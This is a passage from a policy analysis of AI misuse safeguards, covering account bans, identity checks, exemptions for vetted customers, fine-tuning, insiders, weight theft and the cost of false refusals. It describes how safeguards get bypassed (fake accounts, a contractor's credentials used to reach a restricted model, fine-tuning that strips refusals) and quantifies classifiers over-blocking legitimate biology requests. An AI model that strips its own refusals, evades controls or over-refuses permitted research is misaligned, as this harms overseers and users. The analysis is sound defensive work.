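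Linking accounts lets the developer add up flags across them, which exposes an attacker who spreads 200 requests over 200 accounts. The developer can also close new accounts before the attacker uses them, so each usable account costs more. If the developer immediately closes four in five of an attacker's new accounts, the attacker has to open 100 to get 20 that work. At the rates in the example, that takes $100 and 17 hours without identity checks, or $10,000 and 300 hours with them.

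AI companies often rely on outside information to link accounts to a known attacker. OpenAI began its first "Stop News" investigation after reading a threat report by Meta. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes activity that overlapped with that of hacking groups security companies already tracked, and someone had reportedly used the email address behind one ChatGPT account to send phishing messages. Anthropic now shares technical signs of copying campaigns with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

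Linking accounts is most effective against large operations, which leave more traces. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training, but the campaign still completed more than 13 million exchanges. An attacker who needs only 200 exchanges, or only 13, gives the developer much less to compare. Links can also be wrong, because colleagues share payment cards and students share a university's network. A developer that bans everyone connected with a suspicious account will sometimes ban a whole laboratory for one member's behaviour.

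### Testing bans separately

Clymer and colleagues recommend a separate "ban evaluation" to measure how much time an attacker loses to bans. If the developer kept banning its red teamers during the main test, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more by chance.

In the main test, the developer therefore leaves every account open. It tells red teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, so they still have a reason to avoid suspicious requests. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by looking for ways around the identity checks. If this team needs three hours for each new account, a red teamer who would have needed 19 replacements has 57 hours added to their time. The imaginary developer uses a sign-in service such as the US government's login.gov, so that a banned novice would struggle to open a new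 account and would probably attract suspicion by trying.

Red teamers can't legally buy stolen documents or hijack a customer's account, so experts have to estimate how much time these methods would save a criminal. That estimate may matter more than anything the team measures, because the illegal methods are probably the fastest. The penalty also counts only time. It leaves out the risk of arrest, which makes the estimate more cautious. It also leaves out the option of paying a reseller, which would make the estimate less cautious unless the experts allow for it.

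The market for fake accounts can change while a developer's checks stay the same, so Clymer and colleagues are optimistic in suggesting that the developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of checks. Cambridge researchers found that fake account prices rose 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the month before national elections. After Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, vendors stopped selling Russian numbers, though vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. A developer could check current prices every few months with little effort and repeat the full test when prices fall sharply.

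### Privacy and people without documents

Identity checks also put honest users' personal data at risk. Anthropic says that its contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, that Anthropic doesn't copy the images or train models on them, and that it limits how long Persona can keep them. These promises reduce the risk, but a breach at one contractor could still expose customers of many companies. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that the US Government Accountability Office has called this concentration of identity data a systemic concern. In April 2026 the governor of Wisconsin vetoed an age-verification bill partly because of similar risks.

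Enforcing bans conflicts with privacy. To recognise a banned person who returns with a new email address, somebody has to keep a record of their face, identity document or name for as long as the ban lasts. If the contractor deletes everything after a month, a banned user may be able to verify again the next month.

The checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both require a physical government document and reject digital licences, student cards and expired papers. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result. One customer on its forum, in the thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, failed because of a mismatch in the language the software read from a document. The customer had the right papers ready but was told in a reply that the system didn't allow a second attempt.

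Phone checks cause similar problems on a smaller scale. In *Paid ChatGPT Plus user blocked from Codex by mandatory phone verification*, a subscriber with a Chinese number complained that OpenAI's form didn't offer their country code. The subscriber saw only two ways to use a product they had already paid for: getting a foreign SIM card or buying a code from a verification service.

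## Privileged customers, fine-tuning users and insiders

Phone checks and bans are meant for people who sign up on a model's public website or buy ordinary API access. Developers design and test most safeguards for these outsiders, because there are many of them and the developer knows little about each one. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required red-team tests to show that realistic attackers couldn't consistently get dangerous help from any "generally accessible" system. Systems offered to trusted customers with fewer safeguards didn't have to pass that test, but Anthropic had to show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance".

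Several kinds of user have wider or less filtered access than the public.

| Privileged user | Layers lifted or weakened | Intended replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer exempt from classifiers | Some classifiers, and sometimes refusals on research with good and bad uses | Vetting, contractual limits on use, monitoring |
| Customer who fine-tunes a model | Refusals, because the customer changes the model that learned them | Screening of the training data, tests of the finished model |
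| Customer who uses the model through a cloud company | The developer's direct control of the servers and logs | Agreements that hold the cloud company to equivalent controls |
| Government customer | Possibly the developer's view of the logs, if the work is secret | The government's own clearances and supervision |
| Contractor or tester | Release limits and sometimes classifiers, because the job is to test restricted models | Contracts, separate computing environments, personal credentials |
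| Employee | Most of what the developer built for customers | Permissions by role, approval by a colleague, internal logs |

Cloud customers should notice the least difference in safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports consistent classifiers and the same access rules in every environment, though monitoring differed in some technical details. Anthropic also required its hosting partners to keep audit logs and protect against their own insiders. A government that runs a model on a secret network is a harder case, because if the developer can't read the logs, it has to rely on the government to notice misuse by government staff.

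### How developers vet exempted customers

In October 2024, while it was still building these safeguards, Anthropic described a non-binding plan to judge prospective partners by their overall trustworthiness and by how beneficial their intended use was. The company called this vetting a compensating control, meaning that it should make up for the safeguards that Anthropic loosened.

A partner can meet the criterion for use but fail the one for trust, as a start-up with a promising vaccine project and careless password habits would. A respected hospital that can't explain why it needs the exemption would have the opposite problem. Neither criterion would stop someone with a good reputation and a genuine project who also intended harm, because research on protecting people from a pathogen overlaps with research on spreading it.

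By May 2025 Anthropic was offering exemptions from certain classifier actions to organisations it already had a relationship with. It checked that they were legitimate, had basic security measures and had followed its usage policy in the past. Anthropic could switch the classifiers back on if it found misuse. The customer also needed a legitimate business reason, according to a companion document, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), but the listed checks didn't include beneficial use.

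These checks cover only the organisation. A biotechnology firm could pass all of them and still employ the office manager described earlier, who can use the firm's exemption without a scientific reason.

Anthropic considered how an attacker might exploit an exemption, for example by winning approval as a customer or stealing an approved customer's access key. It therefore pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, especially those of exempted organisations. It considered this kind of attack unlikely overall, but its examples leave out an approved customer's employee, who could exploit the exemption without a false application or a stolen key.

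OpenAI addresses this problem by making the customer responsible for its staff. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant has to prove its identity and affiliation and describe a research purpose that fits its institution's mission. The terms also cover:

- channels for reporting misconduct
- basic controls on insiders, such as regular access reviews and background checks where appropriate
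- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme
- notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access

OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and most customers have to cover OpenAI's costs if someone's misuse leads to a claim against the company. These terms give customers a strong reason to supervise their staff. However, applicants confirm their insider controls by ticking boxes on a form. OpenAI can ask for documents but doesn't promise to check every answer. A five-person laboratory may also struggle to supervise itself, since the named overseer could be the person who most needs supervision.

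The 24-hour rule is more useful against a long project than a short one. The skilled attacker in the earlier example needs only 13 answers and could get them all before a colleague suspects anything.

Some safeguards may still apply to exempted customers. In a separate programme for selected institutions, OpenAI lets its models give more detailed answers about research with both good and bad uses, but it still blocks content associated with weapons and monitors for abuse. This stops the most obvious requests but gives less protection against someone who needs only the detail the exemption allows.

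Exemptions have since grown into separate products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Security teams can apply for Mythos through one verification programme and life scientists through another. Anthropic has worked with the US government on access for life scientists and has offered possible exemptions to winners of its rare-disease research grants whose projects might trigger the biology classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a similar two-tier system for cybersecurity at OpenAI.

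### What monitoring can replace

When a developer exempts a customer from a classifier, the developer depends more heavily on monitoring. But exempted customers are harder to monitor because their ordinary work looks suspicious. A virologist may ask ten detailed questions about a dangerous virus in a morning, which would stand out if a student did it.

Suppose an exempted laboratory sends 2,000 such questions a month, and one of its scientists adds 13 with a harmful purpose. If a specialist reviews a random 5% of the questions, the sample has about a 49% chance of including at least one of the 13. The specialist would still have to recognise its purpose. Reviewing every question would ensure that all 13 were seen, but it would take 20 times as much work and expose the laboratory's unpublished research to more people.

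Some customers also don't want the developer to keep any records. Anthropic stores data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It plans to let business customers keep the data on their own systems, where automated checks would run on it. Until then, eligible cybersecurity customers who already have a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. As a result, Anthropic may have the fewest records on some of the customers who also have the fewest filters. It may still be able to check their requests as they arrive, but it would have far fewer records to review if it later suspected an insider.

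### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute for about two decades. He had a security clearance and had helped the FBI examine material from the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

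If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, he would probably have met both of Anthropic's criteria. He had a good professional record, his employer was legitimate, and vaccine research is clearly beneficial. An expert panel that reviewed his psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a clearance, and that the army could have found this out. Better vetting might have caught him, but a software company that checks a customer's legitimacy and security has no access to the medical records of the customer's employees.

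Entry records also showed that Ivins had spent unusually long hours in the laboratory at night before the mailings, but investigators saw the significance of this only later. Logs of a model's use could likewise help solve a crime without preventing it if nobody is looking for the pattern at the time.

There are serious doubts about the FBI's finding. The evidence was circumstantial, and no court tested it. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The Government Accountability Office later criticised the FBI's genetic testing. If the FBI traced the spores correctly but blamed the wrong scientist, the attacker was probably still someone with authorised access. But the committee doubted the tracing, so even that is uncertain.

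The case also provides little evidence about how often vetting fails. Many scientists have worked with dangerous pathogens for decades without harming anyone, and a single attack, even if correctly attributed, isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

### The case for exemptions

Vetted customers are few compared with the public, the developer knows who they are, and they have much more to lose than an anonymous user with a new email address. A scientist who misuses an exemption risks losing their career and going to prison, and their employer risks losing access and paying damages.

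Exemptions may also strengthen public safeguards. Anthropic argued that people have less incentive to look for jailbreaks if those with legitimate needs can apply for an exemption. A biologist who can apply for access has little reason to develop a jailbreak that might later leak to novices.

A small number of customers can include a large number of people. In June 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, to more than 200 companies and governments. If 200 organisations each gave 50 people access, and one person in 100,000 would try to misuse the model, the expected number of attackers would be 0.1. If each gave 5,000 people access, it would be ten. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep most of the benefit of exemptions by granting them to named scientists instead of whole firms.

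How much an exemption would help a dishonest person also matters. In the earlier patience example, an exemption would restore about 23 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, but less than five to the skilled attacker's. On these numbers, the office manager would gain more from an exemption than the firm's virologist would, if the office manager could do the laboratory work.

If the classifiers became so good that the public model no longer helped the skilled attacker, an exemption would be worth about 23 points to that attacker too. Developers therefore need to vet scientists more strictly as their public classifiers get better at stopping experts.

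### Customers who change the model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A bank, for example, might supply thousands of good replies to customers' questions so that the model learns its products and tone. The bank then has its own version of the model, usually stored on the provider's servers.

Fine-tuning can weaken the refusal layer because a model's refusals come from its training, and the customer is now doing some of that training. Research has shown that a model can lose refusals even when the customer's data is harmless. The developer red-teamed the original model, so the results may not apply to the customer's version.

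Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy that its red-teaming requirement might be difficult or impossible to meet if it gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning access. It also wanted its capability tests to leave a margin in case someone modified the model through one of its own fine-tuning products. In its safeguards report, Anthropic listed fine-tuning among the new forms of access that would require a fresh review before release.

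Providers can screen the fine-tuning data, the finished model or both. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in 2023, it checked their training examples with moderation software. By 2025 its documentation also described testing each finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocking any model that failed too often in one of them. Testing the finished model is the more important check, because it can reveal damage from examples that looked harmless. But a test of broad categories such as hate and violence may not reveal that the model has become more willing to answer a specialist's question about a pathogen.

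If the provider hosts the fine-tuned model, it can still run separate classifiers, keep logs and ban the customer. The provider loses these layers if the customer is also exempt from the classifiers or keeps its own records. In the earlier example of three equal layers, a novice has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past all three, but a one in ten chance if only one is left. A provider should therefore consider a customer's privileges together, since each may seem acceptable when a different team approves it.

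Someone other than the customer may benefit from weakened refusals. If a bank puts its fine-tuned model on a public website, any visitor can use it. The provider hasn't vetted those visitors, and the bank's staff may not know that the model's refusals have changed.

### Contractors and testers

Developers often hire outsiders to test models before or instead of a general release. These testers need to see what the model can do without its usual restrictions, so their credentials are valuable to attackers.

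An incident in April 2026 shows how such access can spread. Anthropic had announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to a limited number of companies because of its cyber capabilities. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) described the contractor's role as only part of how they got in.

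Bloomberg's source said the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity, so the incident may have done little harm. The Next Web quoted Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the access from the report, though it doesn't prove that the company's own monitoring missed the access.

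The access came through a supplier and seems to have required neither a jailbreak nor a fake account. Vetting the companies on the approved list couldn't have prevented it. A developer that restricts a model to experts therefore has to apply similar checks to everyone who helps test and host it, including junior and temporary workers.

### Employees

Anthropic has treated its own staff differently depending on the type of insider and the capability of the model. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard was meant to prevent theft of the weights of models that might help novices make weapons. In version 2.2, the standard covered "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones or anyone working under a state's influence.

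The terms "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" referred to access, not skill. A basic insider had no access to the systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider had lasting access to those systems or could request it for a limited time. A highly skilled hacker in the sales department could therefore count as a basic insider. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, the employees best placed to steal the weights.

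The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025 and described this as a minor revision, but it substantially changed the assumed attacker, because an engineer acting alone out of anger or greed was now out of scope. Anthropic first applied the standard to a released model later that month. The timing suggests it may have adjusted the standard to what it could then achieve, though it also promised to keep improving its protections.

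Anthropic still supervised these employees, although they were out of scope. By then it required anyone who needed access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. If one employee in 1,000 were dishonest, two people chosen at random would both be dishonest about once in a million cases. But employees don't choose colleagues at random, and an honest colleague may approve a routine request without thinking, so the real protection is weaker than this figure suggests.

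An employee can also misuse a model without stealing it. Staff may have access to internal versions with fewer restrictions than any customer gets, and could ask one for help with a weapon. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, directly addresses this possibility only at its highest threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress.

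At that point, Anthropic recommends that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access should be unable to get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would probably need an internal usage policy and controls strong enough to restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic offers this as advice for the whole industry rather than as a commitment. Anthropic itself plans to keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

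Being stricter at this threshold makes sense because someone who secretly controlled such a model could gain enormous power. But an employee with a biology degree could get dangerous help from a much less capable model. At the two chemical and biological thresholds, Anthropic's recommendations focus on misuse through products and on theft or unauthorised modification of the model, and don't separately address an employee who has permission to use an unrestricted internal version. Anthropic may have unpublished rules for this, and relatively few employees may have such access, but outsiders can't judge from its public policy how well it protects against this kind of misuse.

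A company also has difficulty enforcing controls on its own chief executive. At Anthropic, the CEO and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they need board approval only in some cases. Logs and approval rules can restrain the CEO only if someone else runs them and the CEO can't overrule or dismiss that person.

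## State programmes and the theft of model weights

The checks on customers and employees work only while the model stays on servers the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights avoids those checks and the classifiers, and can train the model to stop refusing requests.

According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), someone who stole a model's weights would still need computing power and the model's architecture, which they might work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At that price, the novice in the earlier examples could get 200 answers of 1,000 tokens each for about $1. Someone who rented hardware for a few questions would pay more, but far less than the $78 million that training GPT-4 reportedly cost.

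The person who misuses a model can be someone other than the person who stole its weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Suppose a novice has a 0.1% chance of getting past three layers of safeguards, as in the earlier example, and there is a 2% chance that somebody steals and publishes the weights. The novice's chance of getting dangerous answers is about 2.1%. A fourth layer that stops 90% of the novices who get past the first three would reduce it only to 2.01%.

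Anthropic has argued that theft adds little to the danger from novices. When it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it said this danger comes from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft. This argument is plausible if the thief is an intelligence service that keeps its copy secret. It is less convincing if the thief posts the model online, because the developer can fix a jailbreak but can't recall a published copy.

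### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND divides attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each. A system at level 3, for example, can probably stop attacks of class OC3 and below. RAND also suggests measures for each level, including multiple independent security layers for the top three.

| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Independent layers |
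| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur attempts, such as those of hobbyist hackers | – |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | – |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

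The classes describe operations, so one state's operations can fall into two of them. An intelligence agency might run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones. A developer that aims for level 4 therefore assumes that no leading state will make stealing its model a top priority.

RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification. OC3 includes both a disgruntled employee and a foreign crime syndicate, although defending against each requires quite different measures. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a similar investment.

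States also have methods that weaker attackers lack. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible for the lower three classes but feasible for at least one of the top two. A state can reuse tools it has already built. If a new way to break into a browser costs $500,000, a criminal may have to pay that for one attack, while an intelligence agency that already has it pays much less for each further use.

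The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought RAND's level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The higher levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

### The levels that developers choose

| Developer | Ability of the model | Recommended security | The developer's own plan |
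| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Severe misuse for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Level 2+ | Apply this level, or another that Google judges adequate |
| Google | AI progress speeds up substantially | Level 3 | The same |
| Google | Full automation of AI research | Level 4 | The same |
| Anthropic | Helps novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve its existing protections |
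| Anthropic | Replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons | Roughly level 4 | Protections at least as strong as the existing ones, for more kinds of use |
| Anthropic | Full automation, or dramatic acceleration, of AI research | Roughly level 4 | Ambitious research projects on security |

"Level 2+" is Google's term for RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures cover much of the OC3 class, so Google seems unwilling to rely completely on its argument, described earlier, that would-be weapon makers are unlikely to be such capable thieves.

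Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model for cyberattacks, but it considers higher security probably unjustified because defenders could respond to a theft with automated defences and society could adapt. But defenders can respond to the theft itself only if they know about it, and according to RAND, most state-level intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

Google can also accept a lower level if its security matches that of other models with similar capabilities. If its competitors all stayed at level 2, Google could do the same without breaking its policy. OpenAI has its own High and Critical standards, which don't correspond directly to RAND's levels.

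The EU code of practice lets developers choose which attackers to consider, so it doesn't set a RAND level either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its template *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) mainly on the code. The template uses level 3 for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks, help non-experts make weapons or speed up AI research, though METR notes that the code doesn't prescribe these tiers. A developer could meet METR's level 3 goal without being protected against standard operations by leading states.

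### Who is responsible for stopping states

Anthropic recommends level 4 for the industry at its two highest thresholds but doesn't promise to reach it alone. It relies on the collective-action argument described earlier, that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The argument has some force for weight theft, because a state needs to steal only one good model.

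Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a state has an independent 30% chance of stealing each one. The state then has a 66% chance of stealing at least one. If one company cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to 53%, but if all three do, it falls to 14%. Google similarly argues that its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them.

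If every company waits for the others, though, nobody protects against the state. The argument is also much weaker for a company whose model is well ahead of the rest, since a thief can't get the same abilities elsewhere. In the example, such a company would cut the state's chance of getting those abilities from 30% to 5% by acting alone.

Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' overall safety if all of them can make such a case. But both promises apply only to models that meet its threshold for automating AI research. A model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist might not meet that threshold, even if Anthropic were far ahead in biology.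 Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

Level 4 may also be too low for a model that automates AI research. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) cite a company approaching this ability as a primary reason for level 5. They expect attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 highly skilled people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Anthropic wants developers to argue that even users backed by top-tier states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but level 4 covers only those states' standard operations.

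### Whether anyone can reach level 5

RAND didn't think level 5 was possible in 2024 and expected that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. Under its draft, development would take place on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in an even more isolated part of this network, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. For example, if the weights take up two terabytes and the only way out carries 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder who controlled every computer inside would need about 231 days to send them all out.

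Limiting outbound data is harder for a public chatbot. A service that sends a million four-kilobyte answers an hour sends two terabytes of text in about three weeks. A limit high enough for its customers would also let a thief remove two terabytes of weights in that time, unless the developer noticed. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

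The draft network is for training and internal use, so it would not protect a copy of the same model that serves the public. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* partly addresses this gap with a design for running models securely that developers could build today with proven technology. The design's fixed software and limited connections make it suitable for uses such as national security and emergency response, but poorly suited to a product with millions of customers.

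Other obstacles are outside a developer's control. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and the makers of commercial AI chips don't design their security features to withstand physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds an economic reason for government involvement: each extra layer of security costs the company much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society.

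Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level and warns that AI will increasingly help less-resourced attackers. If AI agents soon let a criminal group do what only an intelligence agency can do now, a developer could keep every level 3 measure in place and no longer be safe from criminals.

Securing a model's weights would not stop a state from learning how the company built it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's scale to the techniques behind AI models. These techniques can leak through a conversation or a conference talk. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state that stole two years of that progress could train an equivalent model with about an eighth of the computing power. It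 could also copy some of a model's abilities through fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic says three Chinese companies did.

### What a state gains from a model

A state programme with its own experts may learn little from a model but still save time. If 50 specialists each finish their work in four-fifths of the usual time, they do the work of about 62. Slow experiments would reduce this gain in a weapons laboratory, but it could be much larger in cyber operations, as the GTG-1002 campaign suggests.

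A public model may also make a state's work harder to trace, because malware written with a chatbot that thousands of criminals use has fewer features that point to one government's programmers. But the model's developer can see the requests, as Anthropic could with GTG-1002. A stolen or freely downloadable copy is better for secrecy because the developer receives no requests.

States that lack experts in a particular weapon could gain the most. A model that replaced the missing expert could save such a state years of training or a risky attempt to recruit a foreigner.

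Many states with little skill in making weapons may also struggle to steal model weights, but some could be good at hacking. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A state like that could be very good at stealing weights even if it had little expertise in virology. A state that can't steal a model might still get a copy from an ally, or use an ordinary account and face the same classifiers as everyone else.

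### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. This lets a hospital, for example, run a model without sending patients' records to another company. The US agency NTIA notes that it also limits the ability to monitor misuse. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards can therefore wait for a comparable open model. In the earlier patience example, 26.4% of novices succeeded with an unprotected model, and safeguards that added 30 weeks cut this to 3.6%. If an equally useful open model appears 17 weeks after the closed model's release, a novice who starts on release day can wait for it and then work for 20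 weeks. About 8.5% would last the full 37 weeks. The safeguards still prevent two-thirds of the successes, but stronger ones would prevent no more among novices who are willing to wait. A novice who starts 17 weeks after the release can use the open model immediately.

The wait for an open model could be longer for particular dangerous skills. Epoch's figure is a general estimate, and developers of open models can remove hazardous biology from the training data or withhold a model that is too capable. Under METR's template, a developer would not openly release a model that gives non-experts significant help with chemical or biological weapons. But the wait ends for everyone if even one developer publishes such a model.

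Open models can also weaken the security rules for closed ones. Google may lower its recommended security if other public models have similar capabilities and weaker protection. METR's template doesn't require protecting the weights of a model that is less capable than an open-weight one. By Epoch's estimate, a leading model could fall outside this requirement about four months after its release.

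For a state programme that plans in years, waiting four months for an open model to catch up is a minor delay. Guarding the weights against such a programme matters most when the model can do something no open model will match for a long time, or when a four-month lead is valuable, as it could be if the model speeds up AI research.

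## What designing against experts costs legitimate users

Developers bear most of the cost of protecting model weights. Refusals and classifiers also burden users, because they sometimes block harmless requests, and they tend to block more of them when a developer tries to stop experts.

Few honest people ask for complete instructions for making a weapon, so blocking those requests inconveniences almost nobody. An expert attacker is more likely to ask the same questions that other experts ask at work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of ordinary research that could look dangerous. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A filter strict enough to stop a malicious microbiologist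 from asking about such work will also block many legitimate researchers.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

In a hypothetical example, a model receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. The developer can tune the filter to catch only novices or both novices and experts.

| Filter aimed at | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | False blocks per catch |
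| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 90 | 0.05%, or 50,000 | 556 |
| Experts | 95 | 0.5%, or 500,000 | 5,263 |
| Difference | 5 | 450,000 | 90,000 |

The stricter filter catches five more malicious requests than the novice filter, but it also blocks 450,000 more harmless ones. Even with the novice filter, about 99.8% of blocks are mistakes. It stops only one in 2,000 harmless requests, but harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by a million to one.

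The stricter filter could still be worth having if a successful attack would do enough harm. Suppose each false block wastes $1 of a user's time, so each extra catch costs $90,000. If the attack would cause $1 billion in damage, the catch is worthwhile if it has more than about a one in 11,000 chance of preventing the attack. That threshold falls to about one in 11 million for a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion, and rises to 4.5% for a break-in that would cost $2 million. The case for strict filters is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for ordinary cybercrime.

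Nobody can measure a probability of one in 11 million, though, and a developer that relied on such a figure could justify almost any filter. A single block also rarely stops an attacker, who can reword the request or try another model.

A filter that covers only a narrow subject would wrongly block fewer requests. Suppose biology accounts for 1% of requests, or a million a day, and includes all 100 malicious ones. If a biology-only filter had the same error rates, the expert version would wrongly block 5,000 requests a day instead of 500,000, and each extra malicious request it caught would come with 900 more false blocks instead of 90,000.

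The error rates probably wouldn't stay the same, because harmless biology requests are the hardest to distinguish from a biological attack. If all 500,000 false blocks in the original example fell on biology, the filter would reject half of all harmless biology requests. The developer could still truthfully report a false-block rate of 0.5%, because that figure is an average over all traffic and doesn't show how often biologists are blocked.

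### What developers have measured

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems that screened for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first was the team's own version of the older design. In the table, a "serious hole" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

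| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious holes per 1,000 red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, with separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one only for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
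| Production version, which also uses the model's internal computations | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production version had fewer serious vulnerabilities than the older design, refused fewer requests and cost far less to run. Better engineering can therefore reduce the burden on users without weakening protection, although making any of these classifiers stricter would still block more harmless requests.

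The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that ended on 1 January 2026. It includes correct refusals, so the false-refusal rate was lower. But Cunningham and colleagues also found that the component that reads the model's internal computations flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. Scientists may therefore face a refusal rate well above the average.

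For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.05% figure, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers also cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model.

Small tests can't show that a system refuses legitimate requests only very rarely. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens AI agents' plans for writing DNA. It refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, but at 95% confidence the true refusal rate could still be as high as 1.03%, about 20 times the rate for Anthropic's production system. Ruling out a rate above 0.05% would take about 6,000 independent plans with no refusals. The 288 plans also followed fixed templates, so they didn't test how the system reacts to different wording.

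### Biologists and the Fable 5 filter

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it widened its classifiers from a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons to most biology and chemistry requests, partly out of concern about well-resourced attackers. It redirected these requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

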